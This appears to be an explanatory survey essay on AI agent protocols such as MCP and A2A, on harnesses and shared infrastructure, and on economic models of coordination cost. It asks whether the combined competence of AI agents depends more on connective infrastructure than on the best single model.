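# Agent Protocols and Shared Infrastructure, and the Combined Competence of AI Systems

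## Agents, the standards that connect them, and the costs of working together

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions, receives the results and continues towards a goal. An agent might search a database, run code, buy something or hand part of its work to another agent. Most of these actions require exchanging messages with software that somebody else wrote, and since late 2024 developers have been working out shared rules for those messages. A published set of such rules is called a protocol, and it lets separately built systems work together. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares four of them. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The AI company Anthropic released MCP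 in November 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025.

Other standards and services have developed around these two, including searchable lists of agents and tools, identity schemes, payment systems, and marketplaces. MCP, at least, appears to be heavily used. In July 2026, the project that maintains it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This self-reported figure is a poor guide to the number of users because one automated build system can download the same kit many times a day.

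### Model, agent, harness and infrastructure

Suppose a company wants an agent that writes financial reports on listed firms. The agent needs the firm's filings, which are in a database. It also needs statistical work, which a specialist data-analysis agent at another company does well, and recent news, which a publisher sells by the article.

The model is the trained system without any software around it. If someone asks a bare model for the report, it will produce something that looks like one, but it can draw only on its training and the text of the request. It cannot open last quarter's filing, and it may well invent the figures.

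A model becomes part of an agent when software places it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it finishes or gives up. This private software is called the harness, or "scaffold" by some authors. The formula "agent = model + harness" is recent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, traces its popularity to a series of articles by Trivedy for the software company LangChain in early 2026.

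*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop and context management as essential parts. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Context management keeps old tool outputs and test results from filling the model's window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The paper's fuller list of parts also includes memory, retry logic and a verifier, which tests whether the agent did the task instead of relying on the model's claim that it did. In the financial example, the harness would hold the instructions for the report, keep notes between steps, drop pages of the filing that no longer matter, and confirm that the income table adds up before the agent stops.

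Connective infrastructure consists of the shared protocols, registries, identity systems, payment systems and marketplaces that lie between agents and everything they deal with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar concept, "agent infrastructure", as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. The definition excludes memory systems and cloud computing, which an agent needs just to run. The paper compares agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which improve road safety by changing the road instead of training the driver.

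The boundary between harness and infrastructure is unclear in practice. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists MCP servers, the programs through which a database or service offers its functions to agents, among the tools that make up a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, also counts protocol-based interfaces as part of the harness. This is partly right, since an agent can't use MCP unless its harness can handle MCP messages. But the server for the filings database belongs to whoever runs the database, and any compatible agent can use it. A workable test is whether a competitor's agent could use the same component unchanged. By this test, the server and the message rules are infrastructure, while the agent's own list of approved servers and its instructions for when to call them are part of the harness. The distinction matters when explaining why the agent's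 reports improved, because rewritten instructions are a change to the harness and newly reachable filings are a change to the infrastructure.

*Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (Saboo and Overholt, 2026) describes a similar case, a purchasing agent for a restaurant. The agent starts as a bare model that makes everything up, until MCP gives it access to the stock database. A2A lets it consult remote agents that know wholesale prices and quality grades. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gives it a standard way to place an order, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records who authorised the spending and up to what limit. The financial agent could likewise use MCP for the filings, A2A for the analysis, and UCP with AP2 to buy the news articles, provided the publisher supports them. Saboo and Overholt both work at Google, and the guide is partly an advertisement for Google's own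 standards. It demonstrates the protocols without testing them. The sample code simulates the manager's signature on the payment, and the guide gives no figure for how often the whole chain succeeds.

### Why working together costs anything

Each of the financial agent's three dealings has a cost beyond the work itself. For example, somebody has to find the analysis agent before it can analyse anything. Economists have long studied such costs, starting from a puzzle about companies.

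In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can direct production. In a market, labour and materials move to wherever they earn more, but a worker inside a firm changes departments because a manager tells him to. Coase answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer must discover the relevant prices and then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with a single one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

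In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) gave a longer list of these costs: discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting, and settling disputes. He also pointed out that when these costs exceed the gains from an exchange, the exchange does not happen and the benefits of specialisation are lost. If connecting the specialist analysis agent takes a week of engineering and saves an hour of work, the developer will leave the statistics to the general-purpose model, even if it does them worse.

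Coordination cost for AI agents can usefully be divided into five parts: finding a partner, connecting, agreeing terms, paying, and checking the work. Finding, agreeing terms and checking come more or less directly from Coase's list. He discusses paying separately in the lecture, describing money as a way to lower transaction costs, because barter requires a partner who has what the buyer wants and also wants what the buyer has. Connecting is added to Coase's parts because two programs, unlike most merchants, usually can't communicate until someone has built a link between them.

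| Cost | In the financial report | Infrastructure that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Learning that a suitable database, analysis agent and news source exist | Registries; Agent Cards, the files in which A2A agents state their skills and address |
| Connecting | Writing and maintaining the code that exchanges messages with each | MCP for tools and data; A2A for other agents |
| Agreeing terms | Settling the scope of the analysis, the deadline, the price and the permitted use of the articles | Ordering standards such as UCP; marketplace rules |
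| Paying | Authorising, sending and recording the publisher's fee | Payment systems and authorisation standards such as AP2 |
| Checking the work | Confirming that the figures match the filings, and knowing who answers for an error | Identity, certification and reputation systems; audit records; means of undoing an action |

Infrastructure helps more with some tasks than with others. A connection standard removes the need to write some code, but for checking, infrastructure mostly supplies evidence. Chan and colleagues propose, for example, tying an agent's actions to a legal person, certifying its properties, and building ways to reverse what it did. None of these shows whether a regression in the financial report was the right one to run. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that a company can buy an AI system's output but may also have to defend it as its own act, a difficulty that comparisons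 of market costs tend to miss. An audit record could show that the outside agent miscalculated a firm's debt without settling who is responsible for the published number.

Capable models can also lower these costs without shared infrastructure. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. Much of that saving would come from the model's own abilities. For example, a model that reads contracts well cuts the cost of agreeing terms whether or not a standard for contracts exists. The paper also predicts new frictions, including congestion and price obfuscation, and leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

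Lower coordination costs could lead to larger firms rather than a market of many small, independent agents. Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of organising inside a firm and the cost of using the market, so the telephone could make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it cut more. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how agents could reduce coordination costs so far that one company can hold a much wider set of capabilities. The analysis agent in the example might then belong to the same company as the agent that writes the report, and the two would still use the same protocol.

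### The connector arithmetic

Connecting is the easiest of the five costs to count. Before a shared standard existed, a developer who wanted an application to use a tool usually wrote a connector for that pair. Models could already produce structured requests to outside software in 2023, but Ehtesham and colleagues explain that each development framework described tools in its own way, so a description written for one framework needed an adapter to work in another.

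Connecting each of 10 applications to each of 50 tools takes 10 × 50 = 500 custom connectors. Under a shared standard, each application and each tool needs one adapter, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) calls this multiplication of connectors the M×N problem and gives it as the reason MCP was invented. The 500 is an upper limit, because few applications need all 50 tools. The saving is proportionally larger for newcomers. A fifty-first tool would need ten custom connectors to reach every application, but only one adapter under the standard.

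The advantage disappears when the numbers are small. Two applications and two tools need four pieces of code with or without the standard, and a single application with 50 tools needs 50 connectors without it and 51 adapters with it. A standard therefore saves work only once many others have adopted it. If there are two rival standards and every application and tool supports both, the 60 adapters become 120.

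Sixty adapters are far fewer than 500, but someone still has to keep them all current as the standard changes. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake and the session identifiers that earlier versions used. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that migrating would take some work, especially for developers who had relied on those identifiers. It now promises to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

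When any agent may need to deal with any other, the number of pairs grows faster still. Sixty agents form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, build this into a cost model:

C = C_integration(E) + C_verification(T, {k_t}) + C_governance(T)

Here E is the number of connections to maintain, T is the number of tasks in a period, and k_t is the number of suppliers that take part in task t. (The financial report has k = 3.) Without a shared protocol, E grows roughly as n², where n is the number of suppliers. With one, it grows in proportion to n. Governance cost, which covers audits and policy checks, is assumed to rise with the number of tasks under either arrangement. The remaining cost is verification.

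Their argument holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers, k, as k^γ with γ below 1. If γ were 0.5, a task with four suppliers would cost twice as much to check as a task with one. Such slow growth is plausible where a ready-made test works for each supplier separately, but much less plausible where the suppliers' outputs have to agree with each other. For example, the filings database might give revenue by fiscal year and the news article by calendar year. Each figure would pass its own test, but the report that combines them would be wrong. Catching such errors means comparing suppliers pair by pair, so checking can bring back the quadratic growth that the protocol removed from connecting. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that their result fails in that case. Their paper presents a theoretical model with testable predictions, and they disclose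 that they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for business agents.

The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining each connector. Klein and Wieczorek themselves expect agents to write connectors and repair them when an interface changes. If models can do this cheaply, 500 custom connectors are a smaller burden than they were in 2024.

The more serious omission is whether the agent uses the tool well. A working connection to the filings database lets the agent send a query, but the agent still has to pick the right filing, notice that the company later restated its accounts, and recognise when it has enough information. More connections can make this harder. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) cites earlier evaluations of MCP servers that found tools with clashing names, including 755 collisions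 under the name "search". An agent facing several such tools has to work out which one to use. The paper also tested combinations of three models, three protocols and four development frameworks on 300 web tasks. The results suggest that matching the combination to the task can raise the completion rate, so it is risky to credit a success to the protocol or the model alone.

Does the aggregate competence of AI systems depend more on the infrastructure that connects them than on the ability of the best single model? Aggregate competence here means the range and volume of tasks that a population of AI systems can complete reliably when its members may use one another. "Depends more" has several possible senses, which call for different evidence. The question matters because some accounts of a slow loss of human control assume AI systems that are highly competent in aggregate. It is disputed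 whether such competence requires a stronger single model or could come from better connections among models of roughly present ability.

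## What it means for infrastructure to multiply competence

Measuring aggregate competence requires specifying which systems belong to the population, which tasks count, how often an attempt must succeed to count as reliable, and how much money and time the population may spend. A task is within the population's range if the population, using its own means of assigning work, completes it at least that often within the budget. Volume is the number of such tasks it can complete in a given period. If the standard is 90% success for at most $5, a financial report that the agents get right 95% of the time for $3 is within range, but one they get right half the time is not, however good the successful reports are.

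### Best member, head count and output

Aggregate competence can be higher or lower than the ability of the best member. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example with invented numbers. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score, which stays low if either is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. An equal mix averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5, which no member could reach alone. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It requires members with different weaknesses, so combining ten copies of an AI model that writes badly doesn't improve the writing.

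The gain can also disappear in practice. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) compares generalist and specialist agents in theory, but leaves out the overhead of splitting up a task, communicating and putting the parts back together. Its limitations section notes that any of these could cancel the benefit of specialists. In a small set of trials on a web-research benchmark, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that centrally directed teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams built only from the strong model. A perfect organiser would have left the weaker models out, which is why the definition refers to the population's own means of deciding who does what.

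More agents do not always mean more competence either. Copies get more done when the tasks are separate, but on a single task they also have to communicate. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a simple formula for how this affects speed. Suppose agents can divide nine-tenths of a job among themselves, each spends 5% of its time on every agent it talks to, and none waits or duplicates work. Ten agents who all talk to each other finish almost four times as fast as one. Twenty such agents spend 95% of their time communicating and finish no faster than one. If the same twenty are arranged in a tree, where each talks only to those directly above and below it, they finish nearly seven times as fast as one agent.

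A translation service that handles a billion sentences a day has an enormous output but a narrow range. Output also depends on buyers as well as producers. In one of the two markets that Imas and colleagues describe, buyers will pay nothing for output beyond 200 units, so more capable producers could not sell more than that.

### Four readings of "depends more"

The claim that aggregate competence depends more on infrastructure than on models can be read in four ways.

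| Reading | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Do differences in infrastructure or in models account for more of the spread in measured results? | Tests that combine several models with several kinds of infrastructure |
| Next improvement | Would the next feasible improvement in infrastructure or in models add more? | Tests that change one at a time, together with the cost of each change |
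| Bottleneck | Which would hold results back more if the other were perfect? | Tests that make one factor nearly perfect, for example by having people correct every hand-off |
| Growth | Which has contributed more to the increase so far? | Tests of old models with new infrastructure and new models with old infrastructure |

Researchers have measured what share of the variance comes from the harness around a single model, which is narrower than shared infrastructure. The other readings of "multiply competence" need different experiments, and different readings can give conflicting answers even in a very simple system.

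### A chain of ten steps

Suppose the financial report takes ten steps, and a different agent does each one. There are then nine hand-offs. Each step succeeds with probability q and each hand-off with probability h. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the report, the chance of a good report is:

P = q^10 × h^9

With q = 0.95 and h = 0.90, the chain succeeds about 23% of the time. Raising q to 0.98 with better models increases this to about 32%, while raising h to 0.98 with better hand-offs instead increases it to about 50%.

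The exponents alone do not explain this difference. They are the elasticities of the chain's success rate, so a 1% increase in q raises the chance of success by about 10%, and a 1% increase in h raises it by about 9%. One extra percentage point on either factor raises the chance of success to roughly 26%. Hand-offs have the larger effect in the example because they start at 0.90 and have more room to improve. If steps started at 0.90 and hand-offs at 0.98, the chain would succeed 29% of the time. Perfect hand-offs would then add only six percentage points, while raising q to 0.98 would add 39.

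On the bottleneck reading, hand-offs matter more in the original chain, because perfect steps would raise its success rate only to 39%, while perfect hand-offs would raise it to 60%. The growth reading can give the opposite answer for the same chain. If q had been 0.80 and h 0.88 a few years earlier, the chain would have succeeded about 3% of the time. Measured in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, better steps would account for about nine-tenths of the rise from 3% to 23%. Better models would then explain most of the past improvement, even though hand-offs would now be the main obstacle.

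Imas and colleagues cite an informal estimate by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among several agents rather than to long work by a single agent. The estimate leaves out what a single agent gains from shared tools, so it covers only part of the effect of connective infrastructure.

Dividing the work in this chain can also lower the success rate. One agent that does all ten steps at q = 0.95 has no hand-offs and succeeds 60% of the time. With h at 0.90, no team of ten specialists can match it, because even perfect specialists would succeed only 39% of the time. With h at 0.98, the specialists do better than the single agent if each step succeeds more than about 96.7% of the time.

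Real chains are less tidy, because agents can catch and repair errors, and copies of one model may make the same mistake together. Firms also change the chain when the technology improves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that lets AI carry out several neighbouring steps while a person checks only the final output. Adding another step to the AI's part avoids a separate check but lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds. A small improvement in AI may therefore change little until a longer run becomes worthwhile, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once. If so, the effect of the last improvement is a poor guide to the effect of the next. The paper finds that steps carried out by AI cluster together in workflows, as the theory predicts, but this evidence concerns where firms use AI and does not test whether they reorganise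 suddenly.

A harder problem is that h depends partly on the agents themselves. A2A can carry a message between agents in a form that both can process, but the agent that writes the message determines whether it mentions that the company restated its accounts. Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a capability of the worker, human or AI. In their equations, greater skill raises output at every firm size, while better coordination raises the size at which a firm works best. Raising their coordination score from 0.75 to 0.90 increases the best size from 6 workers to between 16 and 17, and above 1 there is no upper limit. An improvement in h could thus come from a better protocol, harness or model.

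### A thousand tasks worth delegating

In the chain, someone has already decided to do the task, but coordination costs also affect which tasks people hand to agents. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks with values spread evenly from $0 to $10. An agent completes a task with probability p. Finding, connecting to, paying and checking that agent costs c, whether or not it succeeds. People delegate a task if p × value exceeds c.

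With p = 0.5 and c = $4, a task must be worth more than $8. There are 200 such tasks and the agents complete half of them, so 100 get done. More generally, people delegate 1000 − 100c/p tasks, and multiplying by p gives the number completed:

Completed tasks = 1000p − 100c

| | c = $4 | c = $1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| p = 0.9 | 500 | 800 |

Here the effects of the two factors add. Better models contribute 400 successful tasks at either cost, and cheaper coordination contributes 300 with either model. With the weaker model, the lower cost brings in 600 more tasks, and half of them, 300, succeed. With the stronger model, it brings in only 333 more, because people were already delegating many of the cheaper tasks, but 90% of the added tasks succeed, which also gives 300.

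The result is different when measured in money. Net value is the expected value of the completed tasks minus the coordination cost of every delegated one. Cutting c from $4 to $1 raises net value by $1,500 with the weaker model and by about $2,170 with the stronger one. Infrastructure adds to the number of tasks completed, but its contribution to their net value grows as models improve. Under a reliability standard that counts only tasks with a 90% success rate, the top row of the table drops to zero, and cheaper coordination helps only if the savings pay for something like a second attempt and a check.

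Variance shares depend heavily on how much the tested models differ. Across the four combinations in the same table, models account for 64% of the variance in completed tasks and coordination cost for 36%. If the evaluator had instead tested models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, with the same formula and the same two costs, models would account for 10% and coordination cost for 90%.

The formula also stops working when c is more than 10p, since no task is then worth delegating. At c = $4, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 achieves nothing. Coordination costs may also have a floor. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) assumes that AI agents cannot reduce the cost of each working relationship below a certain level, because some important decisions still take a manager's attention. If the floor in this example were $3, infrastructure could add at most 100 tasks to the starting position, whereas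 a model with p = 0.9 would still add 400. Checking probably accounts for much of the floor, unless people can reuse the same tests across different combinations of agents, as Klein and Wieczorek's cost model requires.

### Coordination costs and the division of labour

Both examples take the size of the team as given. Economists' traditional answer to what determines it, from Adam Smith, is mainly the size of the market. A village, for example, does not have enough patients to keep a heart surgeon busy. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. Most paediatricians in a city do not specialise in one childhood disease. They would know more about that disease if they specialised, but parents often can't tell what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists.

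In their theory, a team of n people divides a job so that each does 1/n of the tasks. A narrower set of tasks lets each person become better at them, so output per person rises with n. Coordination cost per person rises with n too, because larger teams have more shirking, more bargaining over shares and more misunderstandings. With workers' general knowledge folded into the productivity term A, net output per person is:

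y = A n^θ − λ n^β

Here θ measures the gain from specialising, λ the level of coordination cost, and β how fast that cost rises with team size. The team has a best size because β is larger than θ. If θ = 0.5 and β = 1, the best size is (A/2λ)² members, and each produces A²/4λ after coordination costs. Doubling productivity (A) therefore quadruples net output per person, while halving λ doubles it.

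So the two factors multiply, and higher productivity also makes larger teams worthwhile. Since β exceeds θ, a 1% rise in A always has a larger effect than a 1% fall in λ. Infrastructure could still raise output more than models in practice, because A and λ may change by very different amounts. For example, net output would grow to 2.25 times its original level if models raised A by 50%, but to ten times that level if a protocol removed 90% of the coordination cost.

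Becker and Murphy also point to a difficulty for the growth reading. Standard growth accounting has no separate entry for coordination costs, so when they fall, the gain is counted in the "residual" along with better technology. Someone who compares AI agents' results from 2024 and 2026 makes the same mistake if they record only which model each agent used, because they will credit the models with whatever MCP contributed.

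They support the claim about coordination mostly with illustrations. One is Smith's pin factory. If the market were the only limit on specialisation, the several pin factories in England could have merged and divided the work further. They concede that differences in quality or separate local markets could explain many such cases. The theory also fits people better than it fits copies of an AI model, because its workers start out identical and become specialists through practice. Copies of a deployed model don't usually improve by repeating a task unless the harness keeps useful notes or a developer trains them further, so θ may be small for a team of copies. It could be larger for a population of models with different training, tools or data.

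### A threshold for lasting roles

Becker and Murphy assume that somebody organises the team efficiently. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) asks when agents would settle into complementary roles without anyone assigning them. This question is relevant to the hypothesis, sometimes called patchwork AGI, that general ability will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

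In the theory's simple game, two agents meet and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without a signal to coordinate them, agents end up averaging 2.5, so complementary roles are worth up to 1.5 per agent in each meeting.

To take complementary roles, the agents need a way to tell which of them should go. Each carries an identity, a numerical record of its past actions in different kinds of situation that fades over time. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of their relative standing. The one that appears to rank higher goes, and the other defers. Each then adds its action to its record, which makes the same choice more likely next time. A schema is a convention that links standing to roles in one kind of situation, and it grows stronger when the agents who follow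 it do well.

Lasting roles appear when this feedback outpaces the fading of the records. Near the starting point, where no agent has a role, the condition is:

identity persistence × cognitive capacity × channel fidelity × schema strength > 1

Identity persistence is twice the rate at which actions enter the record, divided by the rate at which the record fades. Cognitive capacity is how well an agent works out its role from noisy readings. It is about 0.4 with one reading and grows with the square root of the number of readings. Channel fidelity rises as the readings become less noisy, and it also depends on how agents are paired. It is twice as high when agents of opposite standing are paired as when pairing is random, and it falls to zero when agents of equal standing are paired.

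In a population with values of 4, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the product is 0.8, and any roles that form will fade. If each agent takes four readings instead of one, its cognitive capacity doubles, the product rises to 1.6 and roles last. Halving the noise or pairing agents of opposite standing has the same effect. With several schemas, each has its own threshold. If the schemas are equally strong, all the roles appear at once.

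Puelma Touzel concludes that a platform's operator could cross the threshold by changing routing, protocols or noise, without changing any agent. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this. On the next-improvement reading, infrastructure is therefore decisive for a population just below the threshold, but a better model could be just as decisive there. Far below the threshold, neither improvement would produce lasting roles. No pairing rule can make up for cognitive capacity below a certain minimum, which is 0.25 in the example. Puelma Touzel calls this minimum irreducible, but its formula includes the noise and the persistence of the records, so an operator who controls those can lower it.

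The result depends on strong assumptions. The population is very large, and agents meet often, change partners each time instead of forming a lasting network, and report their standing truthfully. The set of schemas is fixed in advance. The agents' errors follow a simple statistical pattern, although Puelma Touzel acknowledges that language models depart from rational choice in ways that have no such compact description. The theory predicts a better average payoff in a repeated game, but it does not establish whether stable roles would make agents more competent, in the sense of completing a wider range of real tasks.

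The paper contains mathematics and simulations but no measurements of deployed agents. It proposes a way to monitor a population before roles appear and describes an experiment that could test the theory. The agents would need persistent memory, tasks that reward complementary roles, and a view of each other's standing that the platform can make more or less clear. The experimenters would raise the product slowly and record whether roles appeared near the predicted point.

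## Connecting agents to tools: the Model Context Protocol

MCP mainly makes it easier to connect agents to tools. It defines a small set of messages that every compatible program can send and receive. There is strong evidence that developers have adopted it, but there is less evidence that it makes agents better at their tasks, and the results are more mixed.

### One exchange, step by step

An MCP exchange involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding assistant. It contains the harness and connects to the model. The server is the program through which a database or service offers its functions. The host creates a separate client for each server, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, explains that the clients are separate because a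 server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the financial report example, the news publisher would receive a search query but not the filings the agent had already read, unless the model copied something from them into the query.

The exchange usually begins with discovery. The client sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns a description of each tool it offers. The descriptions are in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A made-up description from the filings database might look like this:

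```json
{
  "name": "get_filing",
  "description": "Fetch one company report for a fiscal period",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "company": {"type": "string", "description": "Stock ticker"},
      "period": {"type": "string", "description": "For example 2026-Q2"}
    },
    "required": ["company", "period"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the name and description to decide whether the tool is useful. The input schema lists the tool's arguments and their types. The harness puts all this into the model's context with the user's request.

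Suppose the model decides that it needs the latest quarterly report from a company called Acme. It chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_filing",
    "arguments": {"company": "ACME", "period": "2026-Q2"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
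      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request, and the `_meta` block tells the server which version of MCP the client uses and which optional features it supports. The server runs the query and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Revenue: $412 million. Restated 3 August 2026."}
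    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness adds this text to the model's context, and the model chooses its next action. Through MCP, the agent has now received the news that Acme restated its accounts, but nothing in MCP makes it correct a growth rate that it calculated from the old figure.

A server can also publish a schema for its results. The host can then check that a revenue figure, for example, is a number, but not that it is correct.

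Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of failure. If the client asks for a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool itself fails, perhaps because the model wrote the time period in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in plain words. The specification recommends passing that explanation to the model so that it can try again, which means recovery depends on how well the model reads error messages.

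Some calls need more information before they can finish. For example, a paid archive might require the user to approve a fee. The server then returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It does not prescribe how an application asks for approval. Servers can attach hints to their tools describing what each one does, but the host must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could mislabel its tools.

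### How MCP differs from an API, function calling and a harness

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a particular service accepts. APIs differ between services, so a developer has to read each one's documentation and write code to match. The filings database probably has an API already, and its MCP server would translate each tool call into an API request. Every MCP server that offers tools answers `tools/list` in the same format, so an agent can use a tool that the agent's developer has never heard of. However, somebody has to maintain the MCP server in addition to the API.

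Function calling is a model's ability to produce a structured request, such as "get_filing, ACME, 2026-Q2", instead of prose. Other software must then carry out the request. Without MCP, the developer has to supply both the list of functions and the code that runs them, but with MCP the server provides the list and the client can already make the call. Most MCP exchanges also use function calling, so a model that is bad at choosing functions will also choose badly among MCP tools.

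The harness determines which tools to show the model, what to keep in its context and when to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves these choices to the application. According to its documentation, MCP covers only the exchange of context, not how applications use models or manage the context they receive. Two agents with the same model and the same filings server can therefore produce reports of different quality.

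### The specification of July 2026

In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new organisation under the Linux Foundation. The MCP project said the purpose was vendor-neutral governance. Anthropic's competitors have good reason to want this before they build products on MCP, because an owner could otherwise change the standard to suit itself. The technical leadership changed less than the ownership, and David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, still manages its releases with others.

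The first new version of the specification after the donation came out on 28 July 2026. It mainly aimed to make MCP easier to run on many machines at once. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) traces the difficulty to MCP's original setting, in which one desktop application talked to one server program on the same computer. A lasting connection worked well there. The client and server agreed on a version and a set of features in an opening handshake, then kept track of the session until one of them closed the connection.

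Suppose the filings database runs ten copies of its MCP server to handle demand. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that a server could issue a session identifier during the handshake, which the client then had to include in every later message. A load balancer that hands requests to the ten copies in turn would send most of those messages to copies with no record of the session, and the calls would fail. To avoid this, the operator had to tie each client to one copy or give all ten a shared record of sessions.

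The July version removes the handshake and the session. Each request carries the version and feature information that the server needs, as in the Acme example, so any of the ten copies can answer it. Requests over the internet also carry the method and tool name in a header, the part of a web message that network equipment reads first. The operator's gateway can then limit calls to an expensive tool without reading each message's body. Servers must also state how long clients can reuse a list of tools before requesting it again. A remote server that once needed special routing can now run behind an ordinary load balancer, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate.

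Discovery no longer requires a handshake either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every server to support a request called `server/discover`, which returns the server's supported versions, features and identity. Clients don't have to use it. Jaiswal described the release candidate a week before the release, and his account differs from the final text in places. He lists OAuth 2.1 and OpenID Connect, two standards for granting access and logging in, as a new requirement, for example. The final list of changes contains no such general requirement, only narrower authorisation rules, including one that forbids clients from reusing credentials with a different authorisation server.

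Some tasks still need the server to remember things between calls. For example, if the financial agent builds a list of comparable companies on the server, the server now returns an identifier for the list, such as `list_82`, and the model has to include it in every later call. The Model Context Protocol project reports that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another, but gives no figures. The model also has to keep track of the list, a small task the connection used to handle, and it can lose the identifier or mix it up with another.

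Another trade-off is that the new version no longer lets a client resume an interrupted stream of results. If the connection breaks, the client must send the request again under a new number. This does little harm when the request is to read a filing, but a repeated request to place an order could place it twice if the server finished the job just before the connection broke and the tool doesn't guard against duplicates.

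The extensions framework separates optional features from the core of MCP. One extension, Tasks, handles long jobs by having the server return an identifier that the client uses to check on the job periodically. MCP Apps lets a server display an interactive interface inside the conversation, and Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets a company's administrator approve a server once for all employees. An extension works only if both sides support it, so two products that fully comply with MCP may still be unable to run a long job together if one of them lacks Tasks.

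The evidence for the benefits to large deployments is mostly testimony from companies that run or sell MCP services. Manufact, a hosting company, reported that the new developer kit helped make its own package about 83% smaller and 25% faster, but it attributed this to separating client code from server code, not to removing sessions. A more telling example is the database company Supabase, which already ran its server without sessions and so found it hard to ask a user for input in the middle of a call. It expects the new retry method to let its tools ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

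### What 177,000 public tools show about use

The largest study of MCP tools so far is *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a kind of bookmark from another user. He added servers from Smithery, a large registry of MCP servers, and checked the result against two popular lists. From these 73,338 candidates, he removed duplicates and unstarred projects and used a model to discard documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

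To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of these servers to monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. The counts run from November 2024 to February 2026.

| Measure | Earlier value | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | About 80,000 (January 2025) | About 14 million |
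| Share of downloads for tools that act | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of new servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

An action tool changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or clicking a button on a website. Stein contrasts these with perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it. A model sorted the tools into the three groups, and its labels matched those of 14 human experts 81% of the time. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so their growing share of downloads comes from what people chose to install. Much of the growth comes from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

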